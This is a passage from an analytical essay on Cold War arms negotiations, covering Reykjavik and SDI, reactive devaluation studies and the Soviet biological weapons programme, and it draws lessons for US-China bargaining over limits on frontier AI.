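Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. On the first afternoon, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Reagan tried to address the Soviet fear of a first strike. He proposed that both countries eliminate their ballistic missiles, and offered to sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of missile defence as the missiles were eliminated.

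By the last session Reagan and Gorbachev were close to a deal far larger than American officials had expected. They would halve their strategic weapons by the end of 1991 and eliminate the rest, or at least all the ballistic missiles, by the end of 1996. During those ten years neither country would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. Before the summit, Moscow had asked for a fifteen-year commitment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reykjavik*. At one point Reagan said he would be fine with eliminating all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev answered that they could do it.

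Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on where the United States could test SDI. Gorbachev's text banned tests of space-based components outside laboratories. Reagan's text allowed any testing that the ABM Treaty permitted, and his administration read the treaty as permitting tests outdoors. In the American notes, the State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986), Gorbachev asked whether Reagan had left out the word "laboratory" on purpose, and Reagan said he had. In the Soviet version, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks*, Gorbachev promised to sign within two minutes if Reagan would accept the restriction. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

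Reagan and Gorbachev each described the clause as more or less important depending on what they were asking for. When Reagan wanted Gorbachev to drop it, he said they were quarrelling over one word. When Gorbachev wanted Reagan to accept it, Reagan said it would destroy his chance of going ahead with SDI. Gorbachev assured Reagan that SDI could continue with laboratory research, but also said that a Soviet leader who gave up the clause would look like a fool in Moscow. It is hard to see why Moscow needed the clause so badly if it would have limited SDI so little.

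Each leader also said he faced opposition at home, a claim that can win better terms whether or not it is true. Reagan said that his critics on the right were "kicking his brains out" and that he had promised Americans he would not give up SDI. The letter from Quayle, Kemp and other conservatives suggests that he was telling the truth, since they objected even to the ten-year delay he had already conceded. Gorbachev was probably telling the truth too, since his Politburo colleagues had warned him against even using the word "concessions" in the negotiations, according to the National Security Archive (2006), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records.

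The two leaders' beliefs also made a trade harder. In the oil field example, the buyer was more optimistic than the owner. At Reykjavik, Reagan, the owner, believed in the shield, while Gorbachev's own experts had told him he could counter it cheaply. Gorbachev still offered a lot, because he wanted the missile cuts for their own sake and thought them impossible without limits on defences, but it was not enough for Reagan.

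### Why Gorbachev did not believe the offer to share

Gorbachev dismissed Reagan's promise to share the technology, saying that the United States would not even share milking machines. Even if Reagan was sincere, Gorbachev had good reason to doubt that the American government would hand its most advanced military technology to its main enemy ten years later, under another president. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told Nitze during the overnight talks that the American terms required "an exceptional level of trust". A week after the summit, the Soviet newspaper Izvestia reported in a headline that Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, had "corrected" him on sharing SDI, according to a translation held by DTIC, the Pentagon's document service.

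Reagan seems to have meant his offer to share the technology. According to records published by the National Security Archive (2017), he had privately told Margaret Thatcher in December 1984 that he would share a successful system even with the Soviet Union. He had nothing to gain from Moscow by telling her this, and she disagreed with much of his plan.

The National Security Archive's historians ask what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted the offer to share the technology. Washington would then have had to deliver despite fierce opposition from the American military, or back down in public. Accepting would have tested the promise, but Gorbachev would have had to give up the laboratory clause at once and start cutting missiles, while the sharing would have come years later, if at all.

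### Did Reagan overstate what SDI was worth?

Reagan believed in SDI and presented it as a way out of the nuclear standoff, though experts were divided on whether any of it would work. The GAO later found that early estimates of the programme rested on optimistic assumptions about how fast the technology would develop. The Nation's *Star Wars II*, a hostile account, blames the physicist Edward Teller, who had convinced Reagan of the promise of an X-ray laser that was mostly speculation.

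If Reagan had only been bluffing about SDI, he would have accepted Gorbachev's offer. It was more than McFarlane or Nitze could have hoped to get for a research programme, and in return Reagan only had to confine testing to the laboratory for ten years. By refusing, he gave up a deal he badly wanted, which is better evidence of his conviction than any of his speeches. He also feared his critics, however, and told Gorbachev that the United States might never build SDI because of the expense, so the evidence is imperfect.

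Reagan's evident belief in SDI helped the advisers who wanted to trade it, because it made Moscow take the programme more seriously. But that belief also made him refuse to trade it away.

### The rigged test that wasn't

In August 1993 the New York Times reported that officials had rigged a missile interception in 1984 and faked other data to mislead Moscow. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says* summarised the story: four unnamed former Reagan officials said the deception had helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars on a response. The false information had also reached Congress, which voted more money for the programme. One source said the target carried a beacon that guided the interceptor to it. Weinberger denied the allegation, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* noted that officials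 with direct knowledge of the tests did too.

The test was the last of four in the Homing Overlay Experiment, which the Army had begun planning in 1976, well before SDI. In each, the Army launched a target from California and tried to hit it with an interceptor from a Pacific atoll. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that the central allegation was false and that the interceptor had hit its target in 1984 using its own infrared sensor, with no beacon to guide it and no explosive charge to fake the result.

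The same investigation confirmed that the Defense Department had planned to make near misses look like hits in order to influence Soviet perceptions. The plan was in place for the first two tests but did not affect the result of either, and the department dropped it before the third. The department never told Congress about the plan. It also did not tell Congress that it had made the target in the fourth test easier for the infrared sensor to see, though the GAO considered that change reasonable.

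The United States did set out to overstate its missile defences to the Soviet Union, though the one test that really succeeded did so without the deception. Moscow could not have known which tests to believe. A government that plans such a deception also has trouble telling its own legislature the truth, because its rival will hear whatever it says there in public.

The claim about tens of billions of dollars does not fit the Soviet documents. Podvig finds that very few of the Soviet responses to SDI were new, that most never got beyond paper research, and that they put no measurable extra strain on the Soviet economy.

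### Moscow unties the package

Before Reykjavik, Soviet officials had treated strategic missiles, medium-range missiles and missile defence as parts of one package. Two days after the summit the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry for ways to defeat an American shield. On 30 October it discussed a new position that would allow SDI tests in the air and at ground ranges, though still not in space. This came close to what Reagan had wanted, but the American secretary of state, George Shultz, would not discuss the new proposals when the two sides met in November. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, then weakened Reagan and drove Poindexter from office.

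In February 1987 Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, argued at a forum in Moscow that the Soviet Union should agree to missile cuts without waiting for limits on SDI. According to Physics Today, the leadership adopted that view two weeks later. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev had made the case to him in a memo on 25 February. At the Politburo the next day, Gorbachev complained that the Geneva talks were reaching a dead end. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggested taking medium-range missiles out of the package that tied missile cuts to limits on SDI, though he called this "a step backwards", according to the notes in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*. Every member who spoke agreed. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty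 on those missiles in December.

Moscow had meanwhile restrained its own space weapons. By the autumn of 1986, while Gorbachev was asking Reagan to keep SDI out of space, Soviet engineers had nearly finished Skif-DM, a spacecraft built to test parts of an anti-satellite laser. The Soviet authorities cancelled the craft's weapons experiments in February 1987. It launched in May but failed to reach orbit because of a software error.

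Podvig attributes the change of position largely to Soviet experts' growing confidence that they could defeat a shield with cheap measures, such as faster-burning missiles and better decoys. The detailed plans for these measures reached the leadership only in July 1987, after the decision to untie the package, so the plans alone cannot explain that decision. But Gorbachev's scientists had told him before Reykjavik that countermeasures would be cheap. The demand that led the summit to fail was therefore less important to Soviet security than he had made it sound.

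### Three verdicts on SDI

Lazzari (2008), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War*, sorts historians into three schools. One holds that SDI was a primary cause of the Cold War's end, because it faced Moscow with a competition it could not win. Another holds that SDI was one more obstacle to agreement and prolonged the conflict. The third, which Lazzari joins, holds that SDI helped end the Cold War but was a secondary cause.

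The first school can point to how much Moscow talked about SDI and to the size of the offer at Reykjavik. Knopf (2004), in *Did Reagan Win the Cold War?*, adds that the American lead in advanced technology made Soviet leaders feel insecure even though many experts expected SDI to fail. But he notes that Moscow never raised its military spending to match Reagan's. Podvig found no sign in the documents that Soviet leaders ever considered trading strategic missiles for limits on SDI. They were prepared to postpone the cuts until Washington changed its mind. When they returned to the arms talks in 1984, their positions were much the same as in 1983.

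On the narrower question of bargaining, the evidence favours the second school. The Soviet Union dropped its demand in 1987 without getting any limit on SDI, which suggests that the demand had mainly been holding up an agreement it already wanted. If SDI had been forcing concessions from Moscow, the Soviet Union should have got something in return for them. Podvig's sources are strong because the officials who wrote them were not writing for American readers. But most come from the collection of one official who worked on the defence industry, so they may understate Gorbachev's own worries.

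Keeping SDI also turned out to be a poor choice. The GAO reported that the United States had spent over $30 billion on it by 1993, when the defence secretary announced the end of the Star Wars era. That was three years before the ten-year laboratory rule that Reagan refused would have expired. The deal might have collapsed even if he had accepted the rule, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that giving up ballistic missiles would require large increases in conventional forces. Even so, Podvig's (2013) description of SDI as "counterproductive as a bargaining chip" seems right.

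### What carries over to AGI

An American promise to share the benefits of AGI would face the same objection that Gorbachev raised about the milking machines. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it will have trouble persuading Beijing that it would later hand over something far more valuable. Sharing something modest first would make the promise more believable.

Moscow could stop worrying about SDI and drop its demand once its experts were confident that they could counter the system cheaply, and something similar may happen with AGI. If Beijing came to think, as Fearon does, that a well-hidden nuclear force would protect it even from a rival with AGI, it could stop making other agreements depend on a limit on frontier AI, and it would concede less to get one.

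The laboratory clause would not work for AI. SDI had to be tested outside the laboratory to show that it worked, and a test in space is hard to hide. Frontier models are developed almost entirely inside data centres, so a rule that kept AI in the laboratory would not restrict the most important work.

The largest difference is that AI already earns money. SDI's only customer was the US government, and Reagan could have confined the program to the laboratory at little cost to anyone but the contractors. A limit on frontier AI would cost companies income and investors part of the value of their investments. Limiting only the most capable new systems could avoid some of this loss by leaving existing products on sale. But the companies would still fight the limit, and they have far more money and more political allies than SDI's designers had.

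Revenue also makes bluffing harder. Anyone can try a released model, so a government cannot exaggerate the model's abilities for long. It can still mislead rivals about unreleased models or about what the next one will do. Rivals can also see how much private money is going into AI, which is better evidence than a speech, though it shows what investors expect and not what the government believes.

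Companies build most frontier AI, so a government cannot use it as a bargaining chip the way McFarlane hoped to use SDI. Reagan controlled SDI but refused to trade it away. A president willing to trade a pause in AI development for concessions would first have to get the companies to pause, through new laws or by paying them, and the other side would want to see that done before conceding anything.

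## Gorbachev's 1986 disarmament plan and the discounting of an adversary's offers

On 15 January 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev publicly proposed that the nuclear powers eliminate all their nuclear weapons by the year 2000. Many officials in Washington called the plan propaganda. The same year, psychologists described its terms to Americans in the street, varying only who was said to have written it. Nine in ten of those told that Ronald Reagan had written the plan thought it at least fair to the United States, compared with fewer than half of those told that Gorbachev had.

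Psychologists use the term reactive devaluation for this tendency to rate a proposal lower because an adversary, or the other side in a dispute, offered it. It could complicate any bargain over frontier AI, since Washington and Beijing would each be judging terms that its main rival had offered or was happy to accept. Some discounting would be sensible, because an adversary's eagerness is evidence of what it expects to gain.

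### The plan and its reception

Under the plan, the United States and the Soviet Union would first halve their strategic weapons over five to eight years and remove medium-range nuclear missiles from Europe. From 1990 Britain, France and China would join by freezing their arsenals, and all the nuclear powers would scrap their short-range weapons and stop testing. From 1995 they would destroy whatever remained. Gorbachev also wanted a ban on space weapons and strict observance of the ABM Treaty, so accepting the whole package would have ended SDI.

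The National Security Archive (2016) has published the memos that followed. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the American arms control agency, told Reagan that the plan was "largely propaganda" and used Reagan's hope for a nuclear-free world "as bait to stop SDI". Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, called it "essentially warmed-over Soviet ideas". Richard Perle, one of Weinberger's assistant secretaries, opposed even discussing a reply in the National Security Council. According to Secretary of State George Shultz, Perle feared that Reagan would then order his staff to work out how to abolish nuclear weapons.

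Reagan did take the plan seriously. When his advisers briefed him on the letter, he asked why anyone should wait until 2000. He repeatedly mentioned that Gorbachev had named a date, which made the plan sound more realistic to him. His diary for 3 February, the day of a meeting on how to respond, records that some advisers wanted to dismiss the plan as a stunt and that he refused. He wanted to endorse the overall goal and start on the details, reasoning that if the plan was a stunt, the Soviets would soon reveal it. Gorbachev suggested much the same test to visiting congressmen in April, asking why Washington did not check his sincerity by accepting.

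Washington did not run that test. Reagan replied on 22 February, more than five weeks after the plan was announced. He praised the proposals as "significant and positive", but his administration meant to negotiate only on medium-range missiles. To Moscow, the delay looked like a lack of interest.

The officials who suspected propaganda were partly right. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, had set his experts to work on the plan in 1985. Gorbachev's spokesman and biographer, Andrey Grachev, writes that the drafters put the chance of American acceptance close to zero and wanted a strong negotiating position and a propaganda victory. Akhromeyev reasoned that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union would benefit from its larger conventional forces. But Gorbachev thought Reagan might agree, and by adopting a plan that his own generals had written, he trapped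 them into supporting deep cuts. A spy among the drafters would have reported accurately that they meant the plan as propaganda, but the report would have misled Washington about Gorbachev's own intentions.

Many of the critics also had objections unrelated to Gorbachev. NATO relied on American nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet advantage in conventional forces, and Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, circulated a paper warning that replacing them would cost more. Margaret Thatcher called the plan dangerous. Shultz told his arms control staff that many of them had opposed abolition when it was Reagan's idea. People who opposed the goal no matter who proposed it were not discounting it because it came from Gorbachev.

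White House staff nevertheless thought the public cared where a proposal came from. Under guidance sent to Poindexter, officials were to treat Soviet ideas as a response to American ones and avoid calling them "Gorbachev proposals". Reagan expected the Soviets to discount American statements in a similar way. At a meeting in mid-1986 he said that the United States did not want the ability to strike first, "but the Soviets probably will not believe us".

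### What changing the name does

*Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross 1995) describes a street survey in which interviewers outlined a plan that began with a 50 per cent cut in strategic weapons and ended with the elimination of nuclear arsenals. When they credited it to Reagan, 90 per cent of respondents thought it even-handed or favourable to the United States. The figure was 80 per cent when they credited it to neutral analysts and 44 per cent when they credited it to Gorbachev. Compared with the neutral analysts, Gorbachev's name lowered the figure by 36 points and Reagan's raised it by only 10, so most of the gap between the two leaders came from distrust of the adversary. The survey probably understates how unfavourably ordinary Americans would have reacted to the real plan, because the version Ross describes left out the ban on space weapons.

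The other side need not be an enemy. In the 1980s many Stanford students wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. Researchers showed students two compromises. In one, the university would immediately sell its holdings in companies that dealt with the South African police or military. In the other, it would set a deadline, and sell everything two years later if apartheid had not been sufficiently dismantled. The students said which was the bigger concession:

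| What the students heard | Ranked immediate partial sale as the bigger concession |
|---|---|
| The university was offering the deadline | 85% |
| Neither plan was on offer | 69% |
| The university was offering the partial sale | 40% |

Students thus thought more highly of whichever plan the university was holding back. The same thing happened when the university made a real decision. Students rated several plans before and after the announcement, and the chosen plan's ratings fell relative to those of an alternative. In a role-play about a dispute with a professor, participants also tended to think less of a compromise once the professor had offered it.

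Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, extended the research to a violent conflict, using plans that negotiators had really written. Israeli Jews rated an Israeli peace plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. Jewish hawks also thought a proposal from a dovish Israeli government was bad for Israel and good for its adversaries, while Jewish doves did not. The hawks evidently saw a government of the other party as something like an adversary, so an American president who signed a limit on frontier AI could meet the same reaction from opponents in Congress, whatever they thought of Beijing.

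Maoz and colleagues also found that people read the same words differently depending on who they think wrote them. *The Impact of Communication Medium on Negotiation During Conflict* (Grant, 2023) gives the example of a "permanent settlement" for the Palestinians, a phrase from the study's materials. Readers took it to mean something like restricted autonomy when they thought Israelis had written it, and something close to an independent state when they thought Palestinians had. Neutral outsiders read it the same way in both cases. A draft frontier limit would be full of such phrases. A government could read "defensive research" as a narrow exception in its own text and as a loophole in the other government's.

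Grant's dissertation includes a preregistered replication in which an online panel of 307 Jewish Israelis read a plan for rebuilding trust and security cooperation. About half were told that a Palestinian delegation had presented the plan, and the rest that an Israeli delegation had. On a nine-point scale of how good the plan was for Israel, the average rating was 5.09 with the Palestinian label and 5.78 with the Israeli one. The label had a larger effect on ratings of how good the plan was for the Palestinians, which averaged 6.74 with the Palestinian label and 5.59 with the Israeli one. The size of the effect did not depend on respondents' politics, whereas Maoz and colleagues found a gap between hawks and doves.

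The effect is real, but it is modest in this replication. The difference of 0.69 is about a third of a standard deviation, and even the devalued plan scored at the middle of the scale. The language of the plan, which should hardly matter, had a larger effect. The half of participants who read it in Hebrew, their native language, gave it an average rating of 5.93, while the half who read it in English gave it 4.86. English lowered the rating whichever delegation had supposedly written the plan. A second study, in which 411 people read only the Palestinian version, found the language effect again, though it was about half as large. Nobody has tested whether an American proposal on AI would fare worse in Beijing in English than in Chinese, but translating it would be an easy precaution.

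None of these experiments was about AI, and none of the participants was a serving negotiator. Pedestrians hearing about strategic arms for the first time know little except who is proposing the cuts, so the proposer's name may influence them more than it influences professionals. *Can Rising Powers Reassure?* (Powers and Strange, 2023) reports survey experiments on staff at American foreign policy think tanks as well as the public, but participants judged a hypothetical rising power's aid and investment, not its offers. The professionals of 1986 all read the same letter from Gorbachev and came to opposite conclusions, and their prior views on SDI and abolition predict who dismissed it much better than his name does.

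### When quick acceptance should worry you

An unbiased government should also discount some of what its rival offers or accepts. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence, determines how much.

Suppose A proposes a frontier limit and B accepts almost at once. A believes that 40 per cent of rivals in B's position would secretly evade the limit. Evaders accept quickly 80 per cent of the time, because they lose little by agreeing to a limit they do not intend to keep. Rivals that would comply have something to lose, so they haggle, and only 30 per cent of them accept quickly. Of every 100 rivals in B's position, A therefore expects quick acceptance from 32 of the 40 evaders and 18 of the 60 compliers. Since 32 of those 50 are evaders, B's quick acceptance raises A's estimate of the chance that B will cheat from 40 to 64 per cent.

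Now suppose A knows that the compliers care little about AGI. Giving it up matters little to them, so they accept quickly 70 per cent of the time. That makes 42 quick acceptances from compliers and still 32 from evaders. If B accepts quickly, the chance that it is an evader is 32 in 74, or 43 per cent, so A learns almost nothing from quick agreement.

| How often compliers accept quickly | Chance of evasion after quick acceptance | Chance of evasion after slow acceptance |
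|---|---|---|
| 30% (AGI matters to them) | 64% | 16% |
| 50% (A is unsure whether it does) | 52% | 21% |
| 70% (AGI matters little to them) | 43% | 31% |

A sceptical B can therefore sign readily without alarming A, as long as A believes the scepticism is real. But B cannot convince A just by saying that AGI is decades away, because a state planning to evade the deal has even more reason to say so, to make its quick signature look innocent. B's real doubts about AGI make the deal possible and mean that B gives up little by signing, but they also make B look dishonest as long as it can only assert them.

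An honest sceptic might pretend to find the terms painful and drag out the talks, since slow acceptance looks much better in every row of the table, but evaders can do the same. If evaders learned to accept quickly only 30 per cent of the time, as compliers do, A would learn nothing from the speed of acceptance. A's estimate would return to 40 per cent after months of feigned reluctance, while both sides kept building larger models.

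Without inspectors, even a 40 per cent chance of evasion would be far too high. In the earlier worked example, A lost 60 by stopping its own work, gained 100 from B's restraint, and paid 25 under an even split. A is therefore 15 better off if B complies, but 85 worse off if B's evasion cancels the whole 100. A should then sign only if the chance of evasion is below 15 per cent, and no row of the table has a chance that low. In practice, then, suspicion affects how much inspection A demands, and A will insist on more intrusive checks at 64 per cent than at 43.

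People treat a rival's acceptance of a proposal as bad news. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession* (Maoz, 2006), Jewish Israelis read a news report about a concession that Israel had proposed. They rated the concession more highly if the report said that the Palestinians had rejected it than if it said they had accepted it. The reported reaction affected the ratings of doves but not hawks. If Americans behaved similarly, a limit on frontier AI drafted in Washington could lose support among the Americans most willing to negotiate once Beijing agreed to it.

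Discounting a deal because a rival supports it makes sense only if whatever helps the rival hurts you. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements*, a study of Israeli attitudes to a two-state solution, gives this assumption as one way the other side's support for a deal can reduce one's own. The assumption is roughly right for tariffs but wrong for AI accidents. If Beijing signs quickly because it fears that somebody will lose control of an AI system, its eagerness is a reason for Washington to trust it more.

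### Where inference stops and bias begins

Much of what the experimenters measured could be sound reasoning. Few pedestrians can work out how halving the strategic arsenals would affect the balance between the superpowers, but most would assume that a Soviet leader would not propose something bad for the Soviet Union. Stanford students who thought the university would offer the plan that was easier for it to accept were right to conclude that the other plan was the bigger concession. It is also reasonable to interpret a vague phrase by asking what its author probably meant.

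Reacting to something that carries no information about the terms would show bias. Grant's language effect comes close, because a plan does not become worse for Israel by being in English. The clearest evidence is in *Concessions for Concession's Sake* (Assouline and Trager 2021), a survey experiment on a representative sample of Jewish Israelis, with a companion experiment on Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. The negotiated outcome was the same for everyone. Describing it as a negotiating defeat for one side strongly affected approval, but only among people first primed to feel indignant, and mainly by changing how fair the outcome seemed. Indignation carries no information about a settlement's contents, so an unbiased judge would have no reason to respond to it. Assouline and Trager conclude that moral indignation makes people want concessions for their own sake.

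This is a problem for a trade based on different expectations of AGI, which works because the sceptic gives up something it does not much value. An indignant public on the other side wants it to give up something that hurts. Bland and Ross (2008) drew a similar lesson in *Relational Barriers* from peace work in Northern Ireland and the Middle East: people accept their own losses only when they can see that the other side's losses are real and heartfelt. If Beijing cheerfully stopped research it called overrated, American voters might well ask what they were getting in return for their own concessions. China's leaders could satisfy them by complaining about the loss, but they would then be overstating how much they value AGI to please a foreign audience.

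An adversary's threats can be more persuasive than its promises. In *Threats Versus Promises*, Jewish Israelis read a news report in which Arab leaders appealed for a compromise, framed either as a threat or as a promise. They supported the compromise more when the appeal was framed as a threat. One explanation is that people find an adversary's threats easier to believe than its promises. If so, in AI bargaining "we will race you if you refuse" might persuade Washington where "we will keep our word" would not, though threats also feed the fear that makes states race.

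Inference and bias need different remedies. Evidence about B's research budget can answer A's reasonable suspicions but will do little for an angry legislature. A neutral author may help with both. In the street survey, attributing the plan to neutral analysts closed 36 points of the 46-point gap between Gorbachev and Reagan, so terms proposed by Swiss or Singaporean scientists might get a fairer reading in both capitals than the same terms from either government. A government can also offer several concessions and let its rival choose.

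### What an offer to pay teaches a sceptic

The convinced state faces the reverse of this problem. When A offers to pay B to stop developing frontier AI, B has to ask why A is willing to pay.

Suppose B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AGI will prove decisive. B also thinks A would make such an offer 40 per cent of the time if AGI is going to be decisive, because A's laboratories would have seen signs of it, and only 10 per cent of the time otherwise. Out of 1,000 possible situations, AGI is decisive in 100, and A makes the offer in 40 of those. A also makes the offer in 90 of the other 900. AGI is therefore decisive in 40 of the 130 situations in which B receives the offer, so receiving it raises B's estimate from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent.

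A's offer can raise the minimum payment B will accept. In the worked example, B valued the AI work it would give up at 20. That could be an average of 110 if AGI proves decisive and 10 if it does not, with a 10 per cent chance that it does. If the offer raises B's estimate of that chance to 31 per cent, the average rises to about 41. Assuming B still gains 10 from A's restraint, its minimum rises from 10 to about 31. A will still pay up to 40, so a bargain remains possible, but the price of 25 that both sides would have accepted before the offer is now too low for B. If B thought the offer six times likelier when AGI is decisive than when it is not, its estimate would reach 40 per cent and its minimum would equal A's maximum. At any higher ratio, the offer would leave no price that both sides would accept.

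The calculation omits that if B takes AGI more seriously, it will also be more afraid of A's. If B's gain from A's restraint grew as fast as the value B places on its own programme, B's minimum would stay at 10. Which of the two grows faster probably depends on whether B thinks it could win a race. The offer should mostly make a government more afraid if it believes it is well behind, and more ambitious if it believes it is close.

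A can soften the effect by giving B other explanations for the offer. Tariff relief inside a wide trade agreement has many possible motives, so B would learn less from it than from a payment for stopping AI research. A loud public movement against AI in A's country would also help, since B could attribute the offer to electoral politics. So even a government that wants to be honest about how much it would pay has some reason to disguise what it wants in return.

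Something like this could have happened with SDI. In mid-1986 the CIA's director, William Casey, warned Reagan's advisers that the Soviet proposals were clearly aimed at SDI. Anyone inclined to believe in the shield could have taken the size of the Soviet offer as a sign that SDI would work. The inference would have been wrong, because a buyer's eagerness is good evidence of value only when there are few other reasons for it. Gorbachev had other reasons to make the offer, and his own scientists doubted the shield.

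### Why rational disagreement may not last

Two theorems explain why a deal that rests entirely on different beliefs is fragile. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann considered two rational people who start with the same beliefs and then receive different private information. He proved that if their resulting estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

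Suppose two governments, A and B, each start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that AGI is near, and each runs one secret test. A's test is right 90 per cent of the time and indicates that AGI is near, so A's estimate rises to 90 per cent. B's test is right 80 per cent of the time and indicates that AGI is far off, so B's estimate falls to 20 per cent. If they announce these estimates truthfully, each knows how reliable the other's test is, and the tests err independently, then each can work out the other's result without inspecting its laboratory. A's result gives odds of nine to one that AGI is near, and B's gives odds of four to one against. Together they give odds of nine to four that AGI is near, so both governments should now put the chance at 69 per cent.

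Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended the idea to trade in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). They supposed that people have already made every trade worth making, and that each then receives private information. If the traders are rational and started from the same beliefs, the new information gives them no reason to trade again. Suppose, for example, that A offers to bet B $100 that AGI will arrive by 2030. Whatever one wins the other loses, so over all the situations in which both would take the bet, their average gains add up to zero, and they cannot both come out ahead on average. If B is rational, it should therefore wonder what A knows that makes it willing to bet, and A should wonder the same about B.

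When A pays B to stop its AI work because A expects AGI and B does not, the deal is partly a bet of this kind, with B betting that what it gives up is worth little. On the figures above, if AGI turns out to be decisive, B will have sold something worth 110 for 25.

The no-trade theorem is a much weaker objection to a frontier limit than it first appears, because it rules out only trades made solely to exploit information. Two governments that agreed completely about AGI could still gain by avoiding an accident or saving the cost of a race. They could also value the same outcome differently. One might lose more from the other's success than the other would gain, and sharing test results would not remove that reason to trade.

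The assumption of shared starting beliefs is also doubtful, and neither theorem applies to people who judge the same published evidence differently. How much an offer reveals also depends on what is already public. If American laboratories have said for years that AGI is close, an offer from Washington gives Beijing little new information, and the fourfold ratio in the example is far too high. The offer would be much more informative if it came suddenly from a government that had seemed relaxed until its laboratories finished a secret training run.

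Both theorems also assume that people respect one another's judgement, and people in a conflict rarely do. In what Bland and Ross call naive realism, each side treats its own view as reality and attributes the other's to self-interest or ideology. A sceptical official in Beijing who received a generous offer might conclude that the Americans had been misled by their own companies' advertising. That would be poor reasoning, but it would keep the official from demanding more. Naive realism hinders most negotiations, but here it could preserve the disagreement that the trade depends on.

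Lying also preserves the disagreement. Estimates become common knowledge only if people announce them truthfully, and A has a strong incentive to sound less convinced than it is. If A hides what its laboratories have found, B will keep doubting AGI and accept little in return for restraint. But B will eventually find out, from a public release or its own research.

Bland and Ross write that interim agreements in other conflicts may be possible precisely because the parties have different expectations about the future. Each party signs because it thinks events will go its way, and if they do not, it has few qualms about breaking the terms or ending the agreement. Ceasefires often collapse this way, with each side expecting the other to honour the ceasefire whatever happens while reserving its own right to resume fighting. By the same reasoning, B would be most likely to abandon a frontier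 limit just after a new system convinced it that AGI was near, which is when A would most need B to stay.

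## Two sudden Soviet acceptances: biological weapons in 1971 and medium-range missiles in 1987

Twice in the later Cold War, Moscow accepted an arms limit that it had earlier refused. In 1971 it dropped its opposition to a treaty banning biological weapons, but later that year its leaders approved a vast secret programme to develop them. In 1987 it agreed to scrap its medium-range missiles, as Ronald Reagan had proposed six years earlier, and did so. The United States signed the biological weapons ban although it allowed no inspections. American conservatives compared Reagan to Neville Chamberlain over the missile treaty, despite its provisions for inspection.

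### A ban on weapons that Washington had given up

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its programme to make biological weapons, which spread bacteria, viruses or toxins to harm people, livestock or crops. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Washington had concluded that the weapons lacked military usefulness. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities.

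Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the two superpowers then removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspection from the British draft. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in 1975.

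The Soviet change of mind was easy to explain, because a country with a large nuclear arsenal seemed to have little need for biological weapons. Some Soviet officers agreed. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the Soviet programme, recalled that the military command considered closing the programme in the late 1960s because it was so unproductive.

Instead, the Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971. The new programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that used the drug industry as cover. Seven or eight plants were kept ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if war with the United States seemed likely. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes it as by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of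 its kind.

### Why Moscow built what it had banned

Every Soviet document from the time of the decision is still secret. Zilinskas relies mostly on scientists who worked in the programme, and none of them had the clearance to know what the leadership discussed.

They gave much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, and several colleagues said he had no personal interest in weapons. He reportedly joked that the Central Committee would pay for one weapon but not ten medicines. He argued that the Americans were likely to use genetic engineering to create new pathogens and that the Soviet Union had to do the same.

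His military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the old programme and had to answer officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Genetic engineering let Smirnov argue that antibiotic-resistant plague could kill Americans who had survived a nuclear war, and that germs might offset China's advantage in numbers. Biological weapons became more attractive to Moscow just after Washington had dismissed them. Two governments could make the same mistake about AI if they agreed to a limit while both expected little from AGI, and one of them later saw a breakthrough in its laboratories.

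Brezhnev was also seeking better relations with the West. He is said to have told the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" to get their credits and technology, while the military programmes continued. Signing the convention fitted that policy, and Zilinskas thinks Moscow approved it partly because the programme had a high chance of staying secret. But denying that it had the weapons meant Moscow could not use them as a deterrent.

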